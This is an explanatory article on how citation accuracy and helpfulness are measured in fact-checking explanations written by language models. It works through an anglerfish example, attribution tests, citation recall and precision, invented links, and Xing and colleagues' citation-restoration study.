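# How explanations written by language models are scored for citing sources and for helping the reader

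## Cited explanations and the two criteria for judging them

Automated fact-checking uses software to check claims, and with large language models, the software can now also explain its verdicts in writing. A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, one word or part of a word at a time. Given a claim and some source material, it can write a fluent paragraph on why the claim is true or false, citing sources with numbers in square brackets after sentences.

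Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, judge such paragraphs on two criteria. Transparency is whether an explanation cites its sources properly, so that each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. Utility is whether the explanation helps a reader understand if the claim is true. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. A claim about a fish in their prompts (the written instructions to the model) illustrates this.

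### One claim from start to finish

In January 2020, a photograph of a young girl reaching toward an enormous anglerfish in a museum circulated on Facebook, with a caption giving the typical length of an anglerfish as seven feet. Venezky (2020) checked the claim for the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact in *No, anglerfish do not typically grow to be seven feet long* and rated it "Pants on Fire". According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, anglerfish grow to 3.3 feet at most, and a typical one is less than a foot long. The fish in the photograph was a plaster model from a 2012 exhibition at the Australian Museum.

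Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) used articles like this one in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* to build PolitiHop, a data set of 500 claims and the PolitiFact articles about them. The articles average about 28 sentences. Annotators picked out sets of sentences from each article that were sufficient to settle the claim. A set usually had two or three sentences, and only about a quarter of the claims needed just one sentence. PolitiHop labels claims as true, false or half-true, so Venezky's "Pants on Fire" rating appears as "false" in the anglerfish prompts.

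Xing and colleagues had three models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2, write explanations for 100 claims from PolitiHop. Each claim came with a label and a numbered list of evidence passages, which were the sentences of the PolitiFact article. In half of the experiment, the models used the passages that PolitiHop's annotators had selected. In the other half, each model selected the passages itself and was instructed to find the smallest set that still established the label. The model then received the claim, the label and the selected passages, and wrote one paragraph in a journalistic tone. The researchers instructed it to cite each passage only once and never to cite two in the same sentence.

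Two features of this set-up make the task easier than it looks. First, the model is given the verdict on the claim and only has to justify it, because Xing and colleagues see their system as an addition to another program that classifies claims. Nothing in the procedure would catch a wrong verdict. Second, the evidence comes from a finished fact-check, so a professional has already found the sources, weighed them and written up the result clearly.

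For the anglerfish the selection consists of two passages, which carry the numbers 8 and 10 in the printed explanation:

- Passage 8: the picture in the Facebook post comes from the Australian Museum's 2012 exhibit "Deep Oceans".
- Passage 10: when the exhibit opened, *The Sydney Morning Herald* reported how the museum's team had made an "oversized anglerfish" from a welded metal frame, sculpted material and paint.

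The explanation has five sentences. In paraphrase:

1. The claim is false. (No citation.)
2. One reason is that the picture comes from the 2012 exhibit, which featured an "oversized anglerfish". (Cites passage 8.)
3. This suggests that the fish in the exhibit is not of typical size. (No citation.)
4. *The Sydney Morning Herald* mentioned the many steps involved in making the oversized fish. (Cites passage 10.)
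5. So the fish in the picture does not represent the typical size of anglerfish. (No citation.)

The fourth sentence is cited correctly, because passage 10 contains the newspaper's description. The citation for the second sentence supports only part of it. Passage 8 includes the exhibit and its year, but nothing about the fish being unusually large. The word "oversized" comes from passage 10. This is a small flaw in transparency, and it is easy to miss because the sentence is true.

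The explanation's bigger flaw is in utility, because it doesn't tell the reader how long an anglerfish is. Figures from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration settle the question, but neither of the selected passages includes them, so the explanation doesn't either. The explanation does establish that the photograph shows an outsized model, which means the photograph isn't evidence that anglerfish reach seven feet. Without the figures, though, it doesn't show that they are shorter than that. Fixing this would require a different selection of passages rather than better citations.

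### What the model reads and what it remembers

The anglerfish procedure is a small version of a common design called retrieval-augmented generation. A search engine or some similar program finds pages that seem relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer using the question and the text of those pages. In the anglerfish case, Venezky had already fetched the text by hand. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined four commercial products of this kind, among them Bing Chat and perplexity.ai, which returned a paragraph with citations where an ordinary search engine returns a list of links.

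Besides the passages it is given, a model can draw on parametric knowledge, which is what it learnt in training and is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. This knowledge is broad but stops at the date of the training text, which is one reason for adding a search engine. A question about the last Winter Olympics, for example, needs a page newer than the model. Models can still rely on parametric knowledge when given the right passages. Xing and colleagues saw models ignore the evidence passages and write statements from what they had learnt in training. They warn that some of PolitiHop's information may now be out of date, so a passage can conflict with what the model learnt.

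A hallucination is a fluent statement that a model produces without any basis. Writers use the word loosely, sometimes for a statement that is false and sometimes for one that is missing from the model's sources. If the sources didn't give the length of an anglerfish and a model added the correct length from memory, that would be a hallucination only in the second sense.

### Where the criteria come from

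Xing and colleagues, citing a 2012 review, start from the concern that merely calling a claim "false" without giving reasons can produce a backfire effect, in which people believe the false claim more firmly than before. Later research has largely allayed this concern. According to Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, backfire effects occur only occasionally, and Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, found no evidence of one among 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa who judged rumours about the 2024 Olympics.

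A better reason for writing explanations is that they may help people remember the correction. Flynn and Li, of McMaster University, summarise a 2019 experiment in which neither a bare retraction nor a fuller refutation made people believe the misinformation more. They interpret the results to mean that people forget a simple retraction while the false claim may still feel familiar, whereas a refutation gives them more detail to recall later. If so, an explanation is worth having even if a bare "false" does no harm, and its content matters more. A reader might remember a detail such as "typically under a foot long", which the five sentences above leave out.

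The idea of transparency comes from journalism. In Nieman Storyboard (2025), a site on the craft of reporting, one journalist advises annotating a first draft with footnotes so that a fact-checker can follow links and other traces back to the source. Xing and colleagues cite a fact-checking guide by Allison Baker and Viviane Fairbank, two journalism graduates. Ryan (2022) describes their work on the guide in *The language of all journalists*. Xing and colleagues take from the guide the principle that journalists curate their sources and make sure every cited statement is accurate, and they apply the same standard to language models. They define transparency in terms of citing "properly" and test it by hiding a citation and seeing whether people can put it back where it belongs.

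Utility comes from a different source, the rating of search results. Liu and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that "The response is a helpful and informative answer to the query". They called the result perceived utility, an apt name because the scale records a reader's impression of having been helped. Xing and colleagues narrowed the question to suit fact-checking and asked how helpful the explanation was "in clarifying the truthfulness of the claim". This question is more demanding, because a paragraph on deep-sea museum exhibits could be informative and still leave the reader unsure whether the claim about the fish is true.

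Researchers were scoring the two criteria separately before either paper appeared. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind. GopherCite passed a user's question to Google Search, read the pages that came back, and wrote a short answer with a quotation beneath it. The software forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so GopherCite could not invent one. Menick and colleagues relied on human raters to judge whether the quotation supported the answer.

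Raters judged each answer on two criteria. An answer was "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, which ruled out off-topic or incoherent answers. It was "supported" if the quotation was enough, without further information, to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with those exact words. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible because it explains nothing. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, GopherCite gave an exact date in 1977, but its quotation contained no date, so raters marked the answer as plausible but not supported. With its best settings, GopherCite gave answers that were both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions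 and 67% of a set of questions that called for an explanation.

"Plausible" is a less demanding standard than utility, because a reply can be reasonable without teaching the reader anything. "Supported" is close to what transparency requires, but GopherCite attached only one quotation to each answer, and a fact-check rarely relies on a single sentence. In an explanation with several citations, any of them could point to the wrong passage.

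### Support, truth and use

A reader who sees a citation tends to assume that the source supports the sentence, that the sentence is true, and that the model wrote it because of the source, but none of these guarantees the others.

An answer can be supported by its source and still be false, as Menick and colleagues found when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters judged this false answer plausible and supported. Across the test, they judged 59.3% of answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% counted as truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the requirement that the system quote a source. Few, if any, pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings, so the system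 could easily find a quotation for the false answer but not for the true one. The mistaken belief that people use only a tenth of their brain did not cause this problem, because there are articles debunking it.

A statement can be true even if the passage it cites does not support it. Suppose the model in the anglerfish example had written that a typical anglerfish is less than a foot long, and had cited passage 8. The statement would be true and the most useful one in the paragraph, but the citation would be wrong because passage 8 is about where a picture came from. Factuality, the truth of a statement about the world, is therefore separate from transparency, and Xing and colleagues state explicitly that their evaluation does not assess factuality.

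Whether the model used the source is the hardest of the three to settle, because the finished text may look the same either way. GopherCite produced its answer first and its quotation second. Menick and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The documents appear in both factors, so the model had the pages in its input when it wrote the answer and may well have relied on them. But the quotation appears only in the last factor, where it is chosen to go with an existing answer. For example, GopherCite answered that the ancestors of the domestic goat came from western Asia and quoted a page to that effect. It may have found this on the page, or it may equally have learned it in training and then looked for a matching line. Menick and colleagues say that their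 method does not try to guarantee that the evidence is the reason for the answer. Researchers use "citation correctness" to mean that the cited source supports the sentence, whether or not the model used it, and "citation faithfulness" to mean that the source also influenced the writing.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. The second sentence about the anglerfish cites passage 8, but its phrase "oversized anglerfish" matches passage 10 word for word, so the model very probably took the phrase from passage 10.

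## What it takes for a source to support a sentence

The sentence about the "oversized anglerfish" cites a passage that supports only part of it. How good that citation is depends on what "support" means. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a definition that Liu and colleagues later adopted for their study of search engines. Under this definition, a sentence is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) if a reader would agree that "according to the source", the sentence is true.

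### The "according to" test

A source supports what follows from it as well as what is written in it. Suppose a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. If a model writes that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, the passage supports that sentence. The passage doesn't give his age, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so it is fair to say that, according to the passage, Harrison was 25.

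How much a reader may infer from a source is less clear. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source lists the running times of three films, *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201), and the sentence gives the running time of the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. The formal definition leaves room for such cases because a "generic hearer" must affirm the sentence "with a chosen level of confidence", and whoever runs the test chooses that level.

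The test also requires a sentence that a reader can understand. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked against a source until the reader knows who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues use a term from linguistics, explicature, for a rewritten sentence that makes sense without the surrounding text and is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. If the user asked how old Harrison was when the album came out, the explicature of "He was 25 years old" is "George Harrison was 25 years ..." Replacing "he" with the name would not be enough, because whether Harrison was 25 depends on the date. A fragment can have an explicature too. If someone asks which network shows *Days of Our Lives* and the system answers "NBC", the explicature is "*Days of Our Lives* is on NBC."

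In practice, nobody has to write the explicature down. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine raters to work in two stages. A rater first read the model's text, along with any earlier conversation, and answered whether all of it was understandable. The rater then saw the source and answered whether it fully supported the text. The researchers hid the source at first because people who can see it use it to fill in whatever the sentence leaves vague, and then find that the sentence matches.

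Sources can also be vague. A model wrote that Ann Veneman had received an award from a university in 2009. The source described the award but called its recipient only "she" and "veneman". Three of five raters decided that the source did not support the sentence, because they could not be sure both were about the same person.

### Why automatic scoring skips the rewriting

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for software to do the job. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that pairs three sets of questions with an automatic way to score the cited answers. It uses an entailment model, a small model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. The entailment model receives the cited passages, each with its title, as one text and the language model's sentence as the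 other. It returns 1 if the sentence follows from the passages and 0 otherwise.

This input doesn't include the question or the rest of the answer, so nothing in it shows who "he" is in "He was 25 years old." The entailment model might reject the sentence because no name matches, or accept it because the passage mentions some man of that age. Rewriting every sentence beforehand would avoid this, but it would require another model, whose mistakes would affect the score. Liu and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, judged each sentence in the context of the query and the whole response, so they could work out the explicature.

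The difficulty grows when a citation follows a single word. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example answer about the biggest penguin in the world, in which the word "tallest" has its own citation. The word stands for the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, but a program that compares only "tallest" with the source has almost no information about what the source must support.

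### Hard cases

The most common way to misreport a source is to drop a qualifier. The sentence "Anglerfish are less than a foot long" leaves out only the word "typical", but the source of the figure contradicts it because the largest anglerfish reach 3.3 feet. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to reject any text that leaves out important context or changes even slight details. In their example, the model adds a detail by writing that the New York subway opened in "late 1904" when the source gives only 1904. Leaving out a detail is harmless if the sentence then claims less than the source does, so "1904" would pass if the source gave "late 1904". Dropping "typical" is a mistake because it makes the sentence claim more than the source does.

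Sometimes a sentence needs more than one source. Liu and colleagues consider a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but the two together do, and they argue that a system should not lose marks for combining them. This seems right, since a fact-check often combines findings that no one has published together. But both pages must be about the same thing, which raises the problem of the two Venemans again.

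A source can also contain the right words without supporting the answer. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document on Berlin's excellent night-life, which doesn't state that Berlin is the capital. A model that looks for a passage containing its answer word could easily pick this one, and a hurried reader who sees "Berlin" on the page may accept it as support.

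Other citations are correct but useless. When asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, a system replied that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, which was already in the question, but none to "three months". Wallat and colleagues point out that scores usually average over all the citations in an answer, so a few easy citations like these can raise the score even when the only fact the user asked for has no source.

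Liu and colleagues count a true sentence with no citation as a failure, even one like "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another, and because models sometimes get obvious things wrong. They exempt only questions to the user and statements the system makes about itself. An answer with a citation can also fail because the source leaves out a single detail. One answer in Rashkin and colleagues' data correctly says that the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*, but it fails because the cited document, about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical without giving the year. A person wrote that answer, and people often fail this test. Of the journalists' newspaper summaries that raters could understand, only 54% were fully supported by the accompanying articles. Some of the summaries relied on what a sports fan would already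 know, such as a club's place in the league.

Finally, a sentence can accurately report a source that is false. Rashkin and colleagues told raters not to consider whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and to leave that to a separate check. Under this rule, GopherCite's answer that Red Bull gives you wings counts as supported. Without the rule, a low score could mean either that the model had misreported its source or that the source was bad, and these problems have different remedies.

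### Citation recall and citation precision

The test covers only one sentence, so researchers mostly use two figures to score a whole explanation. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited sources fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Readers cannot check much of the text when recall is low, and they waste time on unhelpful pages when precision is low.

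Recall is the simpler of the two measures. For each sentence, an annotator or the entailment model decides whether the cited passages together support all of it. A sentence with no citation scores 0. Liu and colleagues first remove the few sentences that need no source, while Gao and colleagues keep every sentence because they found that almost all need one.

For precision, the annotators in Liu and colleagues' study judged whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. A citation with full support counts. One with partial support counts only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Precision is then

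(citations with full support + partial citations that count) ÷ all citations.

An entailment model can't apply this rule because it answers only yes or no, and "partly" is not available. Gao and colleagues therefore ask whether a citation is dispensable. They call it irrelevant if two things are true:

- the passage does not support the sentence by itself, and
- the sentence's other cited passages still support it when this one is taken away.

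A citation scores 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and otherwise it scores 0.

Recall and precision can differ, as an example with three passages based on the anglerfish fact-check shows. Passage A gives the typical and maximum lengths of anglerfish. Passage B traces the photograph to the Australian Museum's 2012 exhibit. Passage C describes the materials the museum's team used to make its anglerfish. Two models write the same four sentences, but one cites sparingly and the other cites all three passages after every sentence.

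| Sentence | Sparing model cites | Lavish model cites | Passages that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical anglerfish is less than a foot long. | A | A, B, C | A |
| The fish in the photograph is a model that a museum displayed in 2012. | B, C | A, B, C | B and C together |
| The museum's team built its anglerfish from metal, sculpted material and paint. | none | A, B, C | C |
| Anglerfish do not typically grow to seven feet. | none | A, B, C | A |

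The sparing model's citations support two of its four sentences, so its recall is 50%. All three of those citations help support a sentence, so its precision is 100%. The lavish model's citations support all four of its sentences, so its recall is 100%. But only five of its twelve citations help (one each for three of the sentences and two for the sentence about the photograph), so its precision is 42%.

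Liu and colleagues combine citation precision and recall into their harmonic mean, citation F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The sparing model scores 67% and the lavish one 59%. Gao and colleagues care more about recall, and someone who shares that preference would choose the lavish model. The two explanations are identical in wording, so the difference in scores doesn't reflect what they tell the reader about anglerfish.

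Both definitions of precision give these results, but they differ when a model cites a redundant source. Suppose another passage, D, also traces the photograph to the 2012 exhibit, and a model cites B, C and D for the sentence about the photograph. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, all three count, because each gives partial support, none gives full support alone, and the three together do. Under ALCE's rule, B and D both score 0, because either can be removed without losing any information, and precision for the sentence falls from 100% to 33%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly penalises partial support of this kind. They did not mean to discourage extra sources, since people often cite more than one for an important claim such as medical advice.

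The definition of a citation measure can affect a score more than the choice of model does. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same outputs with ALCE's measures and with a revised version. In one set-up, GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5% by ALCE's definition and 72.3% by the revised one, while its recall changed little, from 23.7% to 26.1%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, and figures from two papers may not be comparable.

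A system can also easily get high citation scores by copying. Gao and colleagues answered each question with the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result as the source. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the short answers that the questions called for. ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4%, with a citation recall of 73.6%. ALCE therefore scores correctness and fluency as well as citations.

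### The unit of scoring

The percentage of text scored as supported also depends on whether the text is divided into sentences or claims. Liu and colleagues score whole sentences, as does ALCE, but a sentence can contain several claims. For example, "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two. If the cited page covers only glass, the sentence scores 0, whereas a method that scored each claim separately would give it half credit.

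Rashkin and colleagues instead scored each output as a whole, so one unsupported phrase makes the entire output fail. Their reason, for summaries, was that a source may support two statements separately but not the impression they give together, for example if the summary puts events in the wrong order. Scoring sentences in isolation would miss this. The drawback is that an output with one stray detail gets the same mark as one that the model made up entirely. A ten-sentence explanation with nine supported sentences scores 90% when each sentence is scored separately and 0 when the output is scored as a whole.

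Results from medicine show how much the reported failure rate depends on whether statements or whole answers are counted. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that breaks a model's answer to a medical question into statements and checks each against the cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of the statements, but nearly half of the same answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

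The gap would be wider if unsupported statements were scattered at random across answers. With a 30% failure rate, the sources would then fully support only about 17% of answers with five statements (0.7⁵). More than half of GPT-4o's answers had full support, which suggests that failures in longer answers cluster, with some answers largely sound and others poor throughout. The rate per statement is what matters to someone looking up one fact, while the rate per answer is more useful to a patient who is going to act on the whole answer.

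### Links that lead nowhere

All of this assumes there is a source to read. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web addresses that models cite exist. Its main comparison covered ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

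Rao and colleagues counted a link as dead if it returned an error or failed to connect, then looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy, and otherwise concluded that the page had once existed and since disappeared. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. The invented share is less certain because the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved would count as invented. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but this error raises the invented share.

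A dead link may have supported the sentence if the model read the page before it vanished, but not if the model invented the address. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had, although these samples were small, at roughly 300 to 400 links each.

Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them revise their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16% to 0.6%. But the tool only checks whether a link works, so a page unrelated to the sentence would still pass.

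Studies of medical references often check whether the references are real or accurate, but not whether they support the claims they are cited for. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, gave in reply to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, but did not assess whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compares references with their records in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and finds 49.34% fully correct. It treats this figure as an upper bound on reliability, since a flawless reference may still be irrelevant. But the figure is an upper bound only if a reference with a small mistake counts as useless. A reference with a misspelt author's name would fail this check, but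 the reader could probably still find the paper, and the paper might support the claim.

### Right answers tied to the wrong passage

A citation can also link to a document that contains the evidence but point to the wrong part of it. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, which averaged about 40 pages. A model had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box on the page marking the paragraph, table or image its answer came from.

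To find out which parts of a document were essential, the researchers hid them one at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer. If it couldn't, they marked the hidden part as crucial evidence. Their main measure, strict attributed accuracy, gives credit only when the answer is right and the boxes either cover enough of the crucial evidence or are judged by a model to support the answer in some other way. A model can therefore still get credit for good evidence outside the parts marked as crucial.

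| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Strict attributed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The three models perform almost equally when judged on answers alone. Between 35% and 52% of failures came from citing the wrong page or the wrong element on the right page, and most of the rest were wrong answers. Imprecisely drawn boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of failures.

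The gap between the two columns only approximates the share of right answers with bad citations, because the answer score averages grades from 0 to 5, whereas strict attributed accuracy counts passes and failures. A follow-up, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), defines that share as the fraction of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence. It also separates evidence that every answer must cite from evidence that is merely helpful, and citing helpful evidence does not lower a model's precision.

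## Transparency measured by hiding citations and having them restored

Xing and colleagues check citations indirectly, rather than asking people whether a source supports a sentence. They delete the citation number of one evidence passage from an explanation, show people the passage, and ask which sentences should cite it. If people put the citation back where the model had it, the model probably cited the passage properly. The more their choices differ from the model's, the lower the explanation scores for transparency.

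The method first appeared in 2024, and the final version of the paper came out in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. In between, the paper's conclusion changed about whether people have to pick the evidence passages or a model can do it.

### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Choose one evidence passage at random and delete its number wherever it appears in the explanation. All other citations stay.
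2. Show an annotator the claim, the verdict, the evidence passages and the explanation, with the chosen passage highlighted.
3. Ask the annotator to click on every sentence that should cite the highlighted passage, or on a button stating that no sentence can.
4. Compare the annotator's picks with the sentences that carried the deleted number.

Since either side of the comparison can contain several sentences, the score measures the overlap between two sets:

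precision = sentences in both sets ÷ sentences the annotator picked

recall = sentences in both sets ÷ sentences that carried the hidden citation

attribution F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Attribution F1 depends only on whether the annotator and the model put the citation in the same place, whereas citation precision and citation recall depend on a judgement about whether the source supports the claim.

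Suppose citation 8 is hidden in the five-sentence explanation about the anglerfish. It stood after sentence 2, which is about the museum's 2012 exhibit. An annotator picks sentence 2 and also sentence 5, which concludes that the fish in the picture is not of typical size. One of the two picks matches, so precision is 1/2. The annotator found the only sentence that had the citation, so recall is 1. Attribution F1 is 2 × 1/2 × 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1), or 2/3.

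| Sentences the annotator picks | Precision | Recall | Attribution F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| All five | 1/5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models could cite each passage only once, so annotators usually have just one sentence to find. An annotator who finds it scores 2 ÷ (number of picks + 1), and one who misses it scores 0.

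### The case for hiding the citation

Xing and colleagues' main argument for their method is that annotators see each sentence in context, whereas an entailment model usually receives it alone.

One of the examples used to train annotators shows how context helps. The claim is that 20 million Chinese people converted to Islam after it was proved that the coronavirus does not affect Muslims. A video supposedly showed the conversions, but it had been on Facebook in May 2019 and on YouTube that November. According to the highlighted passage, both posts came before the first report of the outbreak in Wuhan, on 31 December 2019. One sentence of the explanation begins "These dates clearly predate the first reporting of the new coronavirus". A reader can't tell which dates it means from that sentence alone, but can after reading the two sentences before it, and can then see that it should cite the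 passage.

This is a good argument for showing annotators the whole explanation, but the citations could be left in, as they were for Liu and colleagues' annotators. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) also object to scoring citations by entailment alone. Their framework considers the user's query, the generated text and everything the search returned, without hiding anything.

Hiding the citation does have a different advantage, because the annotator then has to search for the sentence the model cited. An annotator who sees a sentence next to its source only has to agree that they match, and a tired one may agree too easily.

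A more recent fact-checking competition scores citations directly. CheckThat! is a series of shared tasks, in which research teams build systems for the same problem. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a task with nearly the same inputs as Xing and colleagues' experiment: a claim, its verdict and the documents that a professional fact-checker consulted. The system must write a full article with citations. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes one team's entry, the ranking averages four measures: citation precision, citation recall, whether the article entails the one the professional wrote, and whether it covers all the evidence supplied.

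### The annotators and their scores

The experiment combined 100 claims with three models (all 2023 versions) and two sources of evidence (people or the model itself), giving 600 explanations. Five human annotators per claim restored one randomly chosen citation in each explanation and then rated how helpful the explanation was.

The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers screened them in nine pilot rounds in which half the questions were controls with known answers. Two of every three controls had exactly one right sentence. In the third, the researchers had removed the right sentence, and the annotator had to notice that it was missing. The researchers disqualified anyone who made even one mistake on a control. The 68 people in the final round answered new control questions, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy fell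 below 70%.

These checks make it unlikely that people were clicking at random. But a 70% threshold allows annotators who get one control question in four wrong, and they will also miss some citations that the model placed properly, so even a flawless explanation would probably score below 1. The results cover only explanations written by models, so there is no professional's score to compare them with.

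| Evidence picked by | Model | Precision | Recall | Attribution F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 ± 0.29 |
| People | GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 ± 0.29 |
| People | LLaMA2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.31 |
| The model | GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 ± 0.31 |
| The model | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 ± 0.37 |
| The model | LLaMA2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 ± 0.38 |

The best score is 0.74, for GPT-4 with evidence it had picked itself. The score gives partial credit, so this doesn't mean that 74% of its citations were right. An annotator who picks the right sentence and a wrong one, for example, scores 0.67. The spread of 0.31 is large for a score that can't exceed 1. It suggests that many explanations scored at or near 1 while others scored close to 0, so the average is a poor guide to any one explanation's score.

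The prompt used the string "[1][2][3]" to show how citations should look. LLaMA2 scored low partly because it often copied this string into its explanations as if it were a citation. It also inserted random links. Annotators agreed with one another least on LLaMA2's explanations and most on GPT-4's.

### What "fully attributed" means

The researchers could test only one citation per explanation with human annotators. They then gave the same job to language models, which could test every passage in turn. Of the six models they tried as judges, GPT-4 came closest to the human annotators.

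With GPT-4 as the judge and every passage tested, GPT-4's own explanations scored 0.67 when people had picked the evidence and 0.60 when GPT-4 had. Xing and colleagues also counted the explanations in which every citation was accurate:

| Evidence picked by | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 23% | 17% |
| The model | 9% | 5% | 4% |

The paper concludes that even with human-picked evidence, only 31% of GPT-4's explanations "attribute the sources accurately". The figures don't show that each of the other 69% contains a wrong citation.

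A citation counted as accurate if its attribution F1 was at least 0.6. In the anglerfish example, the citation of passage 8 scores 0.67 and passes if a judge picks sentences 2 and 5, but it scores 0.5 and fails if the judge also picks sentence 3. In both cases the judge agrees with where the model put the citation, but in the second the judge thinks one more sentence should have cited the same passage.

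When GPT-4 judged explanations it had written from human-picked evidence, its recall was 0.96 but its precision was only 0.56. It nearly always picked the sentence that had originally cited the passage, but it usually picked other sentences too. The average explanation in this condition drew on 3.16 passages. If GPT-4 recovered each citation 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would recover all of them in about 88% of explanations (0.96 to the power 3.16).

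Most of the failed explanations therefore probably had citations that the judge accepted, plus other sentences that it marked as needing the same citations. A missing citation leaves the reader without a source, but this is a smaller fault than citing the wrong passage. The rule of one citation per passage also made missing citations hard for the models to avoid.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When every passage was tested, the same GPT-4 explanations from human-picked evidence had an attribution F1 of 0.80 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 0.47 with LLaMA3.1. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore give very different shares of "accurate" explanations under the two judges.

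### Whether people need to pick the evidence

A fact-checking system needs much less human work if a model can pick its own evidence without harming the citations. The 2024 version of Xing and colleagues' paper suggested that human-picked evidence may be unnecessary. The abstract of the final version calls such evidence "essential for generating better explanations", but the discussion of human annotators' scores in that version still concludes that "we may not need perfectly curated evidence".

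Xing and colleagues credit the change to more thorough testing. People had tested only one passage per explanation, and in that sample the source of the evidence seemed to make little difference. When models tested every passage, evidence picked by humans did better. The researchers conclude that checking all the citations is important for a complete assessment.

Their own figures for GPT-4's explanations don't fit this account. The table gives the attribution F1 of those explanations according to each judge.

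| Judge | One passage, evidence picked by people | One passage, evidence picked by GPT-4 | Every passage, evidence picked by people | Every passage, evidence picked by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.63 | 0.74 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
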